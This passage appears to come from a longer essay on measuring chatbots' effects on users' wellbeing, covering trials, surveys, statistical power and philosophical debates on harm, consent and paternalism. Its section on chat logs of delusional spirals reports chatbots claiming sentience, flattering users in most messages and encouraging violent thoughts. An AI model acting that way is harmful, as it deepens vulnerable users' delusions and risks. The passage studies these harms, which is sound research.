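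*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot that behaves like a friend is good for people. The researchers altered a language model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to one that joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones.

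| Outcome | Difference for the friendlier versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging people found it | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable | +5.4 points |
| How helpful | No clear difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |

In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. A developer who trained a chatbot on ratings of first conversations would make it friendlier, even though a month of use would not detectably improve users' emotional health. People also initially liked conversations about emotional matters more than conversations about politics, but those assigned to the emotional conversations ended the month with slightly worse emotional health,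 by 0.06 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more over the month but like it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. About 23% of participants showed it. For every 23 people who got a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern. As with job counselling, this difference between groups is only a minimum. It is less clear whether the pattern is a harm, because the researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt when conversations ended, and this sadness rose mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot.

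Luettgau and colleagues ran a much shorter trial, in which participants had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the model's instructions varied across these groups. A ninth group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. At that point, the difference in well-being between those who had discussed a problem and the hobby group was −0.02 on the researchers' combined scale, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

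The trial compared getting advice with having a pleasant conversation with the same chatbot, so it can't show whether getting advice is better or worse than not using a chatbot at all. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to follow it, and the same difference appeared in the hobby group. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

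The researchers also counted participants who got worse. In every group, roughly 6–8% moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms. The similar rates are some reassurance, but if 7% got worse in both groups, under Kallus's bounds the advice could have made anywhere from 0 to 7% worse while preventing just as many from getting worse. The researchers also used a filter that replaced harmful messages before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message, so the trial is a poor guide to the harm from chatbots that have no such filter.

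### Taking chatbots away

To find out whether people would be better off without chatbots, researchers have to compare users with people who go without. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants during that time.

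Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. People in that group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Their mood and wider psychological well-being did not change significantly. The trial therefore gives some evidence that ChatGPT was harming these people under an objective-list theory of welfare that includes friendship, but none under a hedonist theory that measures welfare by mood.

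When the researchers asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% a mixed or negative change. Some people had asked friends, relatives or colleagues what they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

This is the most direct evidence available on whether ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier, but participants knew which group they were in, and people who have just given up AI for two weeks may report feeling more connected because they expect to. The researchers gave the control group a day without AI partly to reduce this effect. They also accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, so, as in the Facebook experiment, the results may not apply to those who value the product most.

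The trial also gives a reason to doubt the headlines about heavy users. If long daily sessions cause loneliness, people who had used AI for longer each day should have gained more from stopping, but Zhao and colleagues found no such relationship. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, but account age was not randomly assigned, so those people may differ in other ways.

### Surveys and collected cases

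In January 2026 the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* published a survey by Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. According to Malay Mail (2026), 10.3% of the survey's 20,847 respondents used generative AI daily, and they had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 20% of other respondents were depressed (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Odds 30% higher would be 0.325, or a rate of about 24.5%.

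A single survey can't show whether AI use leads to depression, depression leads to AI use, or something else, such as losing a job, leads to both. HMP Global Learning Network's *Frequent Generative AI Use Linked to Increased Depressive Symptoms* reports that the association was strongest among people who used AI mainly for personal purposes. Either direction of cause could produce this pattern, because a depressed person may well be more likely to ask a chatbot for support.

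The same team later used three rounds of a national survey to examine whether depression followed AI use. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026) imitated a randomised trial by comparing the later symptoms of people who did and did not use AI, adjusting for other recorded differences. It found no association between AI use and later depression. This makes it less likely that the earlier association reflects harm from AI, although the adjustment can't account for differences the survey didn't record. Perlis and colleagues say they can't exclude harm to vulnerable people.

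*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The Stanford-led team found many of these users through a support group. A language model labelled the messages for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed a delusion. When the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

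The logs contain behaviour that any list of harms would include. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages, and more than 80% of their messages contained markers of flattery or excessive agreement. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. The logs therefore show that safeguards failed in real use, which simulated conversations cannot show.

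But the logs can't show how often this happens, or how many of the 19 would have become deluded without a chatbot. The researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so every remaining log contains delusions whatever the chatbot did. The logs also can't show whether flattery caused the harm, because there was no comparison group. Conversations continued for much longer after a declaration of romantic interest, but Moore and colleagues say that such declarations could either promote heavy use or result from it.

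### Effects too small or too rare to detect

A trial that finds no difference between two groups may simply have been too small. The statistical power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. To compare the averages of two equally large groups, they then need

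people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Effect in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |

Detecting small effects requires large studies, because halving the effect size quadruples the number of people needed. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up people from the groups of an earlier experiment and found no significant differences after correcting for multiple comparisons. Some of the estimated differences were as large as 0.43 standard deviations, however, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

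A trial needs fewer people if researchers measure them both before and after it. If the two scores have a correlation of r, adjusting for the first multiplies the number needed by 1 − r². With r = 0.8, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 2,260 people per group instead of 6,300. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for emotional health at the start, which helps explain their narrow interval. Their finding of no difference is therefore fairly strong evidence against an average effect larger than 0.05 in either direction.

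Low power also makes positive results less reliable. Zhao and colleagues' main result on loneliness has a standard error of about 0.045, calculated from the figures they report. If the true effect is the 0.10 they estimated, another trial of the same size would have only about a 60% chance of reaching significance. Significant estimates from low-powered trials also tend to be too large, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller than 0.10.

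An effect of 0.05 standard deviations can add up to a large harm if it reaches enough people. On a life-satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2 points, it is a tenth of a point, which one person would hardly notice. But if each of a chatbot's 1.2 billion users loses a tenth of a point for a year, the total loss is 120 million WELLBYs.

Rare, severe harms require a different calculation. Suppose that none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a psychotic episode. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no episodes would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.001, so the trial cannot rule out a rate of up to about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. In general, if no events occur, the upper limit on the rate at this confidence level is about 3 divided by the number of people.

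If the harm affects 1 person in 100,000, about 97% of trials with 3,000 people will have no cases, but the same rate among 1.2 billion users would produce 12,000. The trials that found no average effect are therefore compatible with the Stanford logs, because chatbots could contribute to thousands of crises while leaving almost everyone's emotional health unchanged.

A harm is even harder to detect if it is also common among people who don't use chatbots. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of people whose depression or anxiety gets clearly worse from 7% to 7.001%, which is again 1 extra case per 100,000. To detect the difference with 80% power, a trial would need about 10 billion people in each group, more than the world's population.

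For such harms, researchers have to start from the people affected. In a case-control study, they could compare the past chatbot use of patients admitted with a first psychotic episode with that of similar people who had none. They would need only hundreds or thousands of participants, but they would again face the problem that becoming ill may lead people to use chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have worsened their condition. Such counts can alert doctors to a problem, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how many patients used chatbots without getting worse.

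### Effects that come later or fall on other people

Most of these trials lasted a month or less. Zhao and colleagues surveyed participants again two weeks after the two-week group's AI-free period ended. Loneliness was still lower in that group, and its members now also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives. Neither of these last two differences had been significant at the end of the AI-free period, so some effects may take time to appear. However, 76% of the two-week group answered the later survey, compared with 66% of the control group. The later comparison is biased if the people who dropped out of the two groups differed, for instance if those who had been miserable without AI didn't return.

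Longer studies have lost even more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, and contacted them again about a year later. It found that continued use for companionship predicted lower well-being and less contact with other people. But only 37% answered the second survey, and nobody had been randomly assigned to use the service. The study adjusted for dropout statistically, which works only if its model of who drops out is right.

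Companies could measure effects on people better, because they already introduce features to some users before others. If a company with 1.2 billion users withheld a new memory feature from a random 1% of them for a year, it would have a comparison group of 12 million. It would still have to measure something closer to welfare than how often users return, and get their consent to measure it.

A trial that measures only its participants also misses effects on everyone else. When people in Zhao and colleagues' trial asked a friend for help instead of a chatbot, the friend may have enjoyed the company or lost an hour of work, but the researchers recorded neither. The trial therefore understates the benefit of asking a friend instead of a chatbot if the friend also became less lonely, and overstates it if the friend felt burdened. Flattery also affects people other than the user when it makes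 the user less willing to apologise to someone.

Economists call these effects on others spillovers, and they can measure them by randomising whole communities as well as individuals. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) did this with job counselling in France, in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* Across 235 areas, they randomly varied the share of eligible young job seekers who were offered counselling, from none to all. Those who weren't offered it found it harder to get a stable job in areas where many others were. Comparing only people in the same area would have exaggerated the benefit, because some of those with counselling took jobs that the others would have got.

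Researchers could test chatbots in the same way by randomly choosing schools, varying the share of students with access in each, and measuring everyone. This would also show whether the effect of giving up a chatbot changes when a person's friends give theirs up too. But students in the same school resemble one another, so such a trial needs many more people than the formula above implies.

### Consequences that nobody can foresee

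Even a perfect trial of a whole country would end while the effects of an action continued. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argues that this undermines any attempt to judge actions by their overall consequences. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The act looks good, but the woman is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

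Lenman argues that ordinary choices can have such effects too. Suppose a chatbot's long answer keeps a man at his desk for an extra minute, so he and his wife conceive a child a minute later than they would have. As with the fertility clinic's advice, the delay probably means that a different person is born, whose actions will affect who is born later. Within a few centuries, the answer may have changed who makes up a large part of the population. The quality of the answer is negligible compared with everything these people will do, and nobody can know whether the total effect is good or bad.

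A designer might reply that the unforeseeable effects can be ignored because they cancel out, since the delay is as likely to prevent a future tyrant as to produce one. Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies assigning equal probabilities. Even if it does, he thinks the foreseeable effects provide only a very weak reason for a choice. He compares this to choosing between two plans for the D-Day landings when all we know is that one of them would break a dog's leg.

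Hilary Greaves defends the reply in *Cluelessness* (2016), but only for some cases. In the case of the delayed conception, for every story in which answering at length leads to disaster, there is an equally plausible story in which answering briefly does. She argues that it would be irrational to consider one story more probable than the other. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expected value, and we can decide based on the effects we can foresee, however small they are next to the unknown ones. We still don't know which answer will turn out better, but this is true of any decision under uncertainty.

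Her reply works for expected value, but it is not enough for a score that gives harm extra weight. Suppose an answer has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the death of a stranger who would otherwise have lived, and the same chance of saving a stranger who would otherwise have died. The expected value is zero. But if saying nothing is the default action and λ is 1, each answer incurs a penalty of a millionth of a life, because the score counts expected harm twice and expected benefit only once. As the designer includes more of these distant effects, the penalty grows, until the program scores best by never answering anyone. William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen make a similar objection to moral views that count causing harm as worse than failing to benefit, in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021).

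A designer can avoid counting such effects as harm by treating them as chance, as Gelman and Mikhaeil recommend for the two revolvers. Each stranger then has the same risk of death whether or not the program answers, so answering harms nobody. This is reasonable when the effects are truly symmetrical.

Greaves thinks many important choices are not symmetrical. Donating to a charity that prevents malaria saves lives now, but it also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that this makes the future better and that it makes it worse. We cannot treat these as equally likely by default, because we have some evidence on each side and no clear way to weigh it. She calls this complex cluelessness and does not claim to have solved it.

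Her distinction separates a single chatbot answer from a decision about how a chatbot should behave towards a billion people. If Zhao and colleagues are right, widespread use leads people to spend less time together. Over decades, that could mean fewer marriages and weaker communities. The same chatbots could also speed up medical research and give isolated people better advice than they could get elsewhere. These harms and benefits are not symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out, and a two-week trial gives almost no information about their relative size.

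## Turning scores into decisions, and what they leave out

Even if researchers could foresee every effect of a decision on every person, a program would still need a rule for decisions in which some people gain and others lose. Reasonable rules can produce opposite decisions from the same figures.

### One loser and ten winners

Suppose a city uses a program to allocate home care, and the program could move some of Nora's hours to ten other people. On a welfare scale from 0 to 100, Nora would fall from 25 to 9, and each of the others would rise from 64 to 67.

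A utilitarian adds up the changes. Nora loses 16 points and the others gain 30 between them, so the total rises by 14 and the program should move the hours.

A prioritarian also adds up people's welfare, but gives a change more weight the worse off the person is. One way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's welfare, because the square root rises more slowly at higher levels. Nora's welfare falls from 5 to 3, and each of the others' rises from 8 to about 8.185. The sum of the square roots falls by about 0.15, so on this view the program should not change the hours.

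The city could also forbid any act that makes anyone lose more than a set number of points. With a limit of 10, Nora's loss of 16 rules out the change, however much the others gain.

The table shows how many people would have to gain 3 points each before a rule accepted Nora's loss.

| Rule | People who must gain |
|---|---|
| Add up welfare | 6 |
| Add up square roots | 11 |
| Add up logarithms | 23 |
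| Add up −1/welfare | 102 |
| Forbid individual losses above 10 | No number is enough |

The idea of priority doesn't determine which of the three curves to use. A priority rule also needs a meaningful zero. If the scale's zero were 10 points lower, everyone's score would be 10 points higher. Moving the hours would then raise the sum of square roots by 0.17, so the program would move them. Plain addition and the limit depend only on differences in scores, so the decisions under those rules would stay the same.

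The limit has its own problems. It protects people who are already well off, so the program could not take 11 points from someone at 90 to raise Nora from 25 to 60. Its effect also depends on how the program divides up its decisions. Two cuts of 8 points each would pass, although together they take Nora from 25 to 9. The limit can also forbid two acts that together would benefit everyone. If one act takes 16 points from Ana and gives Ben 30, and another does the reverse, both people end up 14 points better off, but each act breaks the limit.

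The designer must also decide whether the limit applies to actual or expected losses. Suppose one policy gives each of 100 people a 1% chance of losing 50 points, and another takes 50 points from one particular person. The total expected loss is 50 points under both policies. A limit of 10 points on each person's expected loss allows the first policy, under which each person expects to lose 0.5 points, and forbids the second.

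Many people would agree with this result. Beckers and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people find it especially troubling to concentrate all the risk on one victim. They discuss a proposal by Heidari and colleagues to weight probabilities so that small ones count for more, but this weighting makes spreading the risk look worse. If a 1% chance counts as 5%, the first policy scores a loss of 250 and the second still scores 50. Beckers and colleagues also add a penalty when harm is concentrated on a listed group. This penalty fits people's reaction better, if the list includes every small set of people, say up to five.

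### Whether harm should count for more than a missed benefit

Adding up welfare counts a point lost the same as a point that someone could have gained but didn't. The harm-penalised utility gives harm an extra weight λ, which needs a moral justification.

In *The Right and the Good*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) holds that people have several kinds of duty that can conflict. He calls them prima facie duties, meaning that each is binding unless a weightier one opposes it. He lists not injuring people as a separate duty from doing them good, and a stricter one. He observes that we don't generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give to another. He thinks people who reflect on this can know it to be true, so he doesn't derive it from a deeper principle.

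Later philosophers have tried to explain why doing harm might be worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes Warren Quinn's argument that people need strong rights against harm if their bodies are to be their own. If others may injure a man whenever they gain more than he loses, he has no real say over his body, and "it seems rather to belong to the human community". Frances Howard-Snyder objects that strict rights covering only the upper half of the body would also give people some say. Fiona Woollard answers that people need protection both from intrusion and from demands to use what is theirs for others, so they are often permitted to allow harm that they are not permitted to do.

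James Rachels used a pair of cases to argue that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought that Jones behaved just as badly as Smith.

Quinn replies that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act. Killing may require a much better reason than letting die, even if doing either for no good reason is equally bad. Shelly Kagan instead argues that Rachels assumes each morally relevant factor makes the same contribution in every situation. If that assumption is false, the distinction could matter elsewhere even if it makes no difference in Rachels's bathroom case. This defends the distinction but creates a problem for designers who use a fixed λ, because they make the same assumption.

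*Shouldn't It Matter to the Victim?* makes the more basic objection that the distinction doesn't matter in the right way to the people at risk. A patient who dies from a treatment loses as much as one who dies for lack of it. Quinn could answer that the first patient also has a stake in who decides what happens to her body, but this is a clearer reason to give her a choice than to choose any particular value of λ.

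Some defences of the distinction between doing and allowing harm apply less well to machines than to people. Frances Kamm argues that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a person can, so reasons based on that status apply to both. Reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without subjective experience. One such reason may be that a doctor is especially responsible for deaths she causes. Woollard's *Doing/Allowing and the Deliberative Requirement* defends the distinction on the grounds that people cannot consider every harmful consequence of what they do. A program that can search millions of records has different limits, so this defence probably gives it less excuse for overlooking harm it allows.

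Designers who accept the distinction between causing and allowing harm must still get a program to apply it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases that most formulas would treat alike. In one, a doctor who has just connected a patient to a respirator disconnects him to save five patients who arrive afterwards. In the other, a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net, and his enemy pulls the net away. The doctor seems to allow a death, while the enemy seems to cause one. But both remove what would have kept someone alive, so a counterfactual formula that treats doing nothing as the default action counts one death as harm in each case.

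Jeff McMahan's test does separate them. On his view, removing protection merely allows harm if the agent provided the protection and it either needs the agent's continuing help or is not yet working. A hospital program could apply this test only if its records showed who had provided each piece of equipment and whether it would keep working without help.

### Bradley's proposal to do without harm

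In *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, Bradley (2012) argues that a general asymmetry between harming and benefiting is hard to defend. In another work, which Beckers and colleagues quote, he calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions, mainly because every tidy definition runs into serious counterexamples. He also suspects that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they already think it wrong.

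Plain comparisons of welfare are an obvious replacement for the word "harm". Maria's clinic would report only that her month was worth 3 with the migraine drug and would have been worth 6 without it. A program could still choose by adding up welfare or by giving priority to the worse off.

An example in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* shows the attraction of comparing utilities directly. Batman can press any of four buttons, which would leave him with a utility of, say, 100, 95, 10 or 5. If he didn't press the second, he would press the first, and if he didn't press the third, he would press the fourth. On the counterfactual account, pressing the second button harms him and pressing the third does not. A program that minimised this kind of harm would wrongly prefer the third button to the second, even though it leaves him with 10 instead of 95. Comparing the four utilities directly avoids this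 ranking, but so does comparing every button with the same default action.

*A Simple Analysis of Harm* nevertheless rejects Bradley's conclusion. It defines harming someone as adversely affecting her well-being, which is a single idea, not a jumble. It adds that if moral views distort some judgements about harm, philosophers can discount those judgements, which makes a tidy definition easier to defend. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it gives a designer no procedure. When Batman keeps the golf clubs he might have given to Robin, the paper finds it unclear whether he adversely affects Robin's well-being and suggests that we should perhaps suspend judgement, which a program that has to return a score cannot do.

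Alastair Norcross keeps the word "harm" but lets context decide when it applies. He agrees in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025) that this view has strange implications. One critic objects that it would let someone say they truthfully called an act a harming yesterday, but that the act was not a harming. Writing down the baseline removes the puzzle, because a claim like "3 points worse than no drug" stays true from one day to the next.

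A designer therefore loses very little by adopting Bradley's proposal when the task is to choose between options. Anyone who wants to give losses extra weight must choose a baseline to measure them from, and calling the result "harm" doesn't change the calculation. The concept of harm is harder to replace in rules that use it to limit what people or governments may do to others.

### Consent

All the rules so far use only people's levels of welfare, but some important facts don't affect those levels. Designers usually try to include such facts by adding a term to the utility function, forbidding certain acts, or passing the decision to a person.

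Suppose a hospital program could order an extra tube of blood to be drawn for research from Omar, who is sedated. Taking it would harm him by 0.1 points and benefit other people by 5 points in total. These figures are the same whether or not he agreed beforehand, even though taking the blood without his agreement would wrong him.

If the program subtracts 2 points for missing consent, the total is still 2.9, so the program takes the blood. If it subtracts 10, it takes the blood whenever the research is worth more than 10.1. A large enough benefit outweighs any finite penalty. Quinn's argument shows that this is wrong because Omar has no real say if his refusal counts only until other people stand to gain enough.

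A ban on taking blood without consent does give the patient a say, but the program then needs a definition of consent. A ticked box in his record doesn't show that he understood the purpose or felt free to refuse. The ban also needs an exception for unconscious patients who will die without a blood test, and a program can apply that exception only by guessing what they would want.

Passing the decision to a doctor works well here because the research blood sample can wait until Omar wakes up and she can ask him. It doesn't work for a platform that changes a million people's feeds overnight.

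### An intrusion that nobody notices

A home robot opens a locked drawer, reads Ana's letters and puts them back. It keeps no copy, nobody finds out, and the rest of her life goes exactly as it would have. If the score measures her mood or her satisfaction with life, the robot has done no harm by any baseline.

A desire theorist can say Ana is worse off if she wanted nobody to read the letters. But the robot seems to wrong her even if she had never thought about it. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* quotes Joel Feinberg's definition, on which one person wrongs another by violating the other's right through indefensible conduct. Wronging someone in this sense doesn't require any loss of welfare.

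A designer might add a penalty for each violation, but that one number would have to reflect both how easily a right gives way and how bad it is to violate the right without justification. Quinn points out that the right to keep the police out of one's home gives way more easily than the right to keep out ordinary citizens. Yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than an unjustified break-in by anyone else. The penalty for police entry must be low so that the police can enter when they have a good reason, but the program will then also give a low penalty to an unjustified police raid.

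Forbidding the act is more promising. The robot can check for permission before it opens a drawer, much as Weld and Etzioni's softbot checked each step before deleting files. Somebody has to list what is private and who may see it, and write exceptions for cases such as smoke coming from the drawer. But the robot can still work out Ana's secrets from things it is allowed to look at, such as her shopping.

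Asking a human reviewer is the worst option if they have to read the letters to decide whether the robot may read them. Having someone audit the robot's access log may still help, since Ana can't complain about an intrusion she doesn't know about.

### Intention

A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many people think it is permissible for the bystander to turn the trolley, although Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised this version, later decided that it is not. Far fewer think it is permissible for a hospital to kill Billy, the healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients.

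Each act kills one person and saves five. If doing nothing is the default action, the expected benefit is 5 and the expected harm is 1 in both cases. A harm-averse program will do both if λ is below 4 and neither if λ is above 4. Beckers and colleagues suggest treating Billy as a group of one that a policy may not single out, but the person on the side track is also a group of one.

One traditional explanation is the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that an agent strictly intends from harm that she only foresees. The bystander's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, but the hospital's plan would fail without Billy. A program that makes explicit plans could test for this by removing the victim from its causal model and checking whether the plan still succeeds. It could then subtract a penalty for using a victim as a means, or refuse to do so at all.

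The test depends on what the designer removes. A surgeon could claim that he intends only to take the organs and would be glad if Billy survived. If the program removes Billy's death but keeps the operation, the plan still succeeds, so the killing passes the test. Many trained systems also have no explicit plan to test, and an auditor who sees only their behaviour may be unable to tell which effects were goals.

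Referring the decision to a person does not help if the intention in question is that person's own. One manager may tell a hiring program to favour local applicants because she wants shorter commutes, and another may do so to exclude an ethnic group who live further away. The program and its scores are identical in both cases, so someone has to investigate the managers.

### Promises

A care robot has promised to bring Ana her walking frame, but it could instead help Ben, to whom it has promised nothing. Suppose either choice would produce a total of 5 points of welfare, even after counting Ana's possible disappointment. A welfare score gives the robot no reason to prefer Ana, but Ross says that in such a case he would not hesitate to keep his promise. Duties like this depend on what has already happened, so a score that counts only future welfare leaves them out.

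Adding a term for promises creates bad incentives. A bonus for each promise kept gives the robot a reason to make many trivial promises, and a penalty for each promise broken gives it a reason to make none, even when Ana needs to know when to expect it.

Requiring the robot to keep every promise is too strict. Ross would break an appointment made for a trivial purpose to prevent a serious accident. He has no formula for less clear cases. He says we study the situation until we form a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing, and "it is never more" than that. A designer who wants to write these exceptions down in advance has to go further than Ross thought possible.

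Ana is the best person to ask in this case because she can release the robot from its promise. A supervisor can only judge whether breaking the promise would be justified. If Ana is asleep or cannot be reached, the supervisor may have to decide anyway.

### Paternalism

Ruth gambles online at night and sleeps badly. Her phone could block the gambling site at midnight against her wishes, and this would raise her welfare from 6 to 7. The block passes all three rules because she gains and nobody loses, but many people would say the decision is hers.

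John Stuart Mill's harm principle gives a reason to leave it to her. As Tahzib explains, the principle allows the state to interfere with people's choices only if those choices harm others or risk doing so. It therefore also counts against taxing gambling merely to encourage people to live better lives. Mill was writing about power over members of a society, but a company that controls someone's phone has some power over her too.

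If the phone follows this principle as a constraint, it needs a definition of harm to others, so it still depends on the concept that Bradley wanted to replace. If that definition is broad enough to include Ruth being irritable with her children after a late night, almost everything she does harms someone and the constraint protects very little. The phone could instead subtract points for overriding her, which wouldn't require a definition of harm. But if the penalty is 2, the phone will still block the site on any night when blocking it would gain her 3.

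The system could leave the decision to Ruth, but she may want different things at different times. She may ask for the block at nine in the morning and try to remove it at midnight. If she set it up herself, enforcing it is more like keeping a promise to her than overruling her, although the designer still has to decide how easily she can remove it. A young child or a confused patient may be unable to make the choice, so the system also needs a way to recognise when someone else should decide.

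### Whether a crude score is better than judgement

Someone can accept all these gaps and still prefer scores, because human judgement has its own faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for dealing with a disease expected to kill 600. One plan would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain plan. When the researchers described the same plan to another group by saying that 400 people would die, only 22% chose it.

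A program that counts expected survivors scores each plan at 200 in either wording. However, a harm-averse score can bring back a similar effect through its baseline. Because the two plans save the same number of people on average, a harm-averse program keeps whichever plan is the default, as with the tuberculosis treatments. The advantage of the score is that the default is written down, so a critic can change it, run the program again and show that the decision depended on it.

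Judgements about harm also seem to depend on people's moral views. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found evidence that people's moral judgement of an act affects whether they describe it as doing harm or allowing it. An official who says her department merely allowed a death may therefore be expressing her opinion that the department did nothing wrong, without giving any independent reason for that opinion.

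The weights in a score are opinions too. Ross made this point against rival theories, under which comparing, say, knowledge with pleasure can only be a matter of opinion. But if the city publishes its opinion as a number, Nora can challenge it. She can dispute the figures of 25 and 9, ask why the limit on losses is 10 and not 20, or show that adding 10 points to everyone's score would reverse the decision. She has much less to challenge if a caseworker tells her only that he considered everything.

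This defence doesn't work if the city keeps the formula secret or if nobody has the power to correct it. It is also weaker when the alternative is a caseworker who has to write down his reasons, since Nora can appeal against those too. He may know that the city promised to keep her hours, which the program has no field to record. The city could use the score for routine cases and let Nora appeal to someone who can override it but must explain why in writing.
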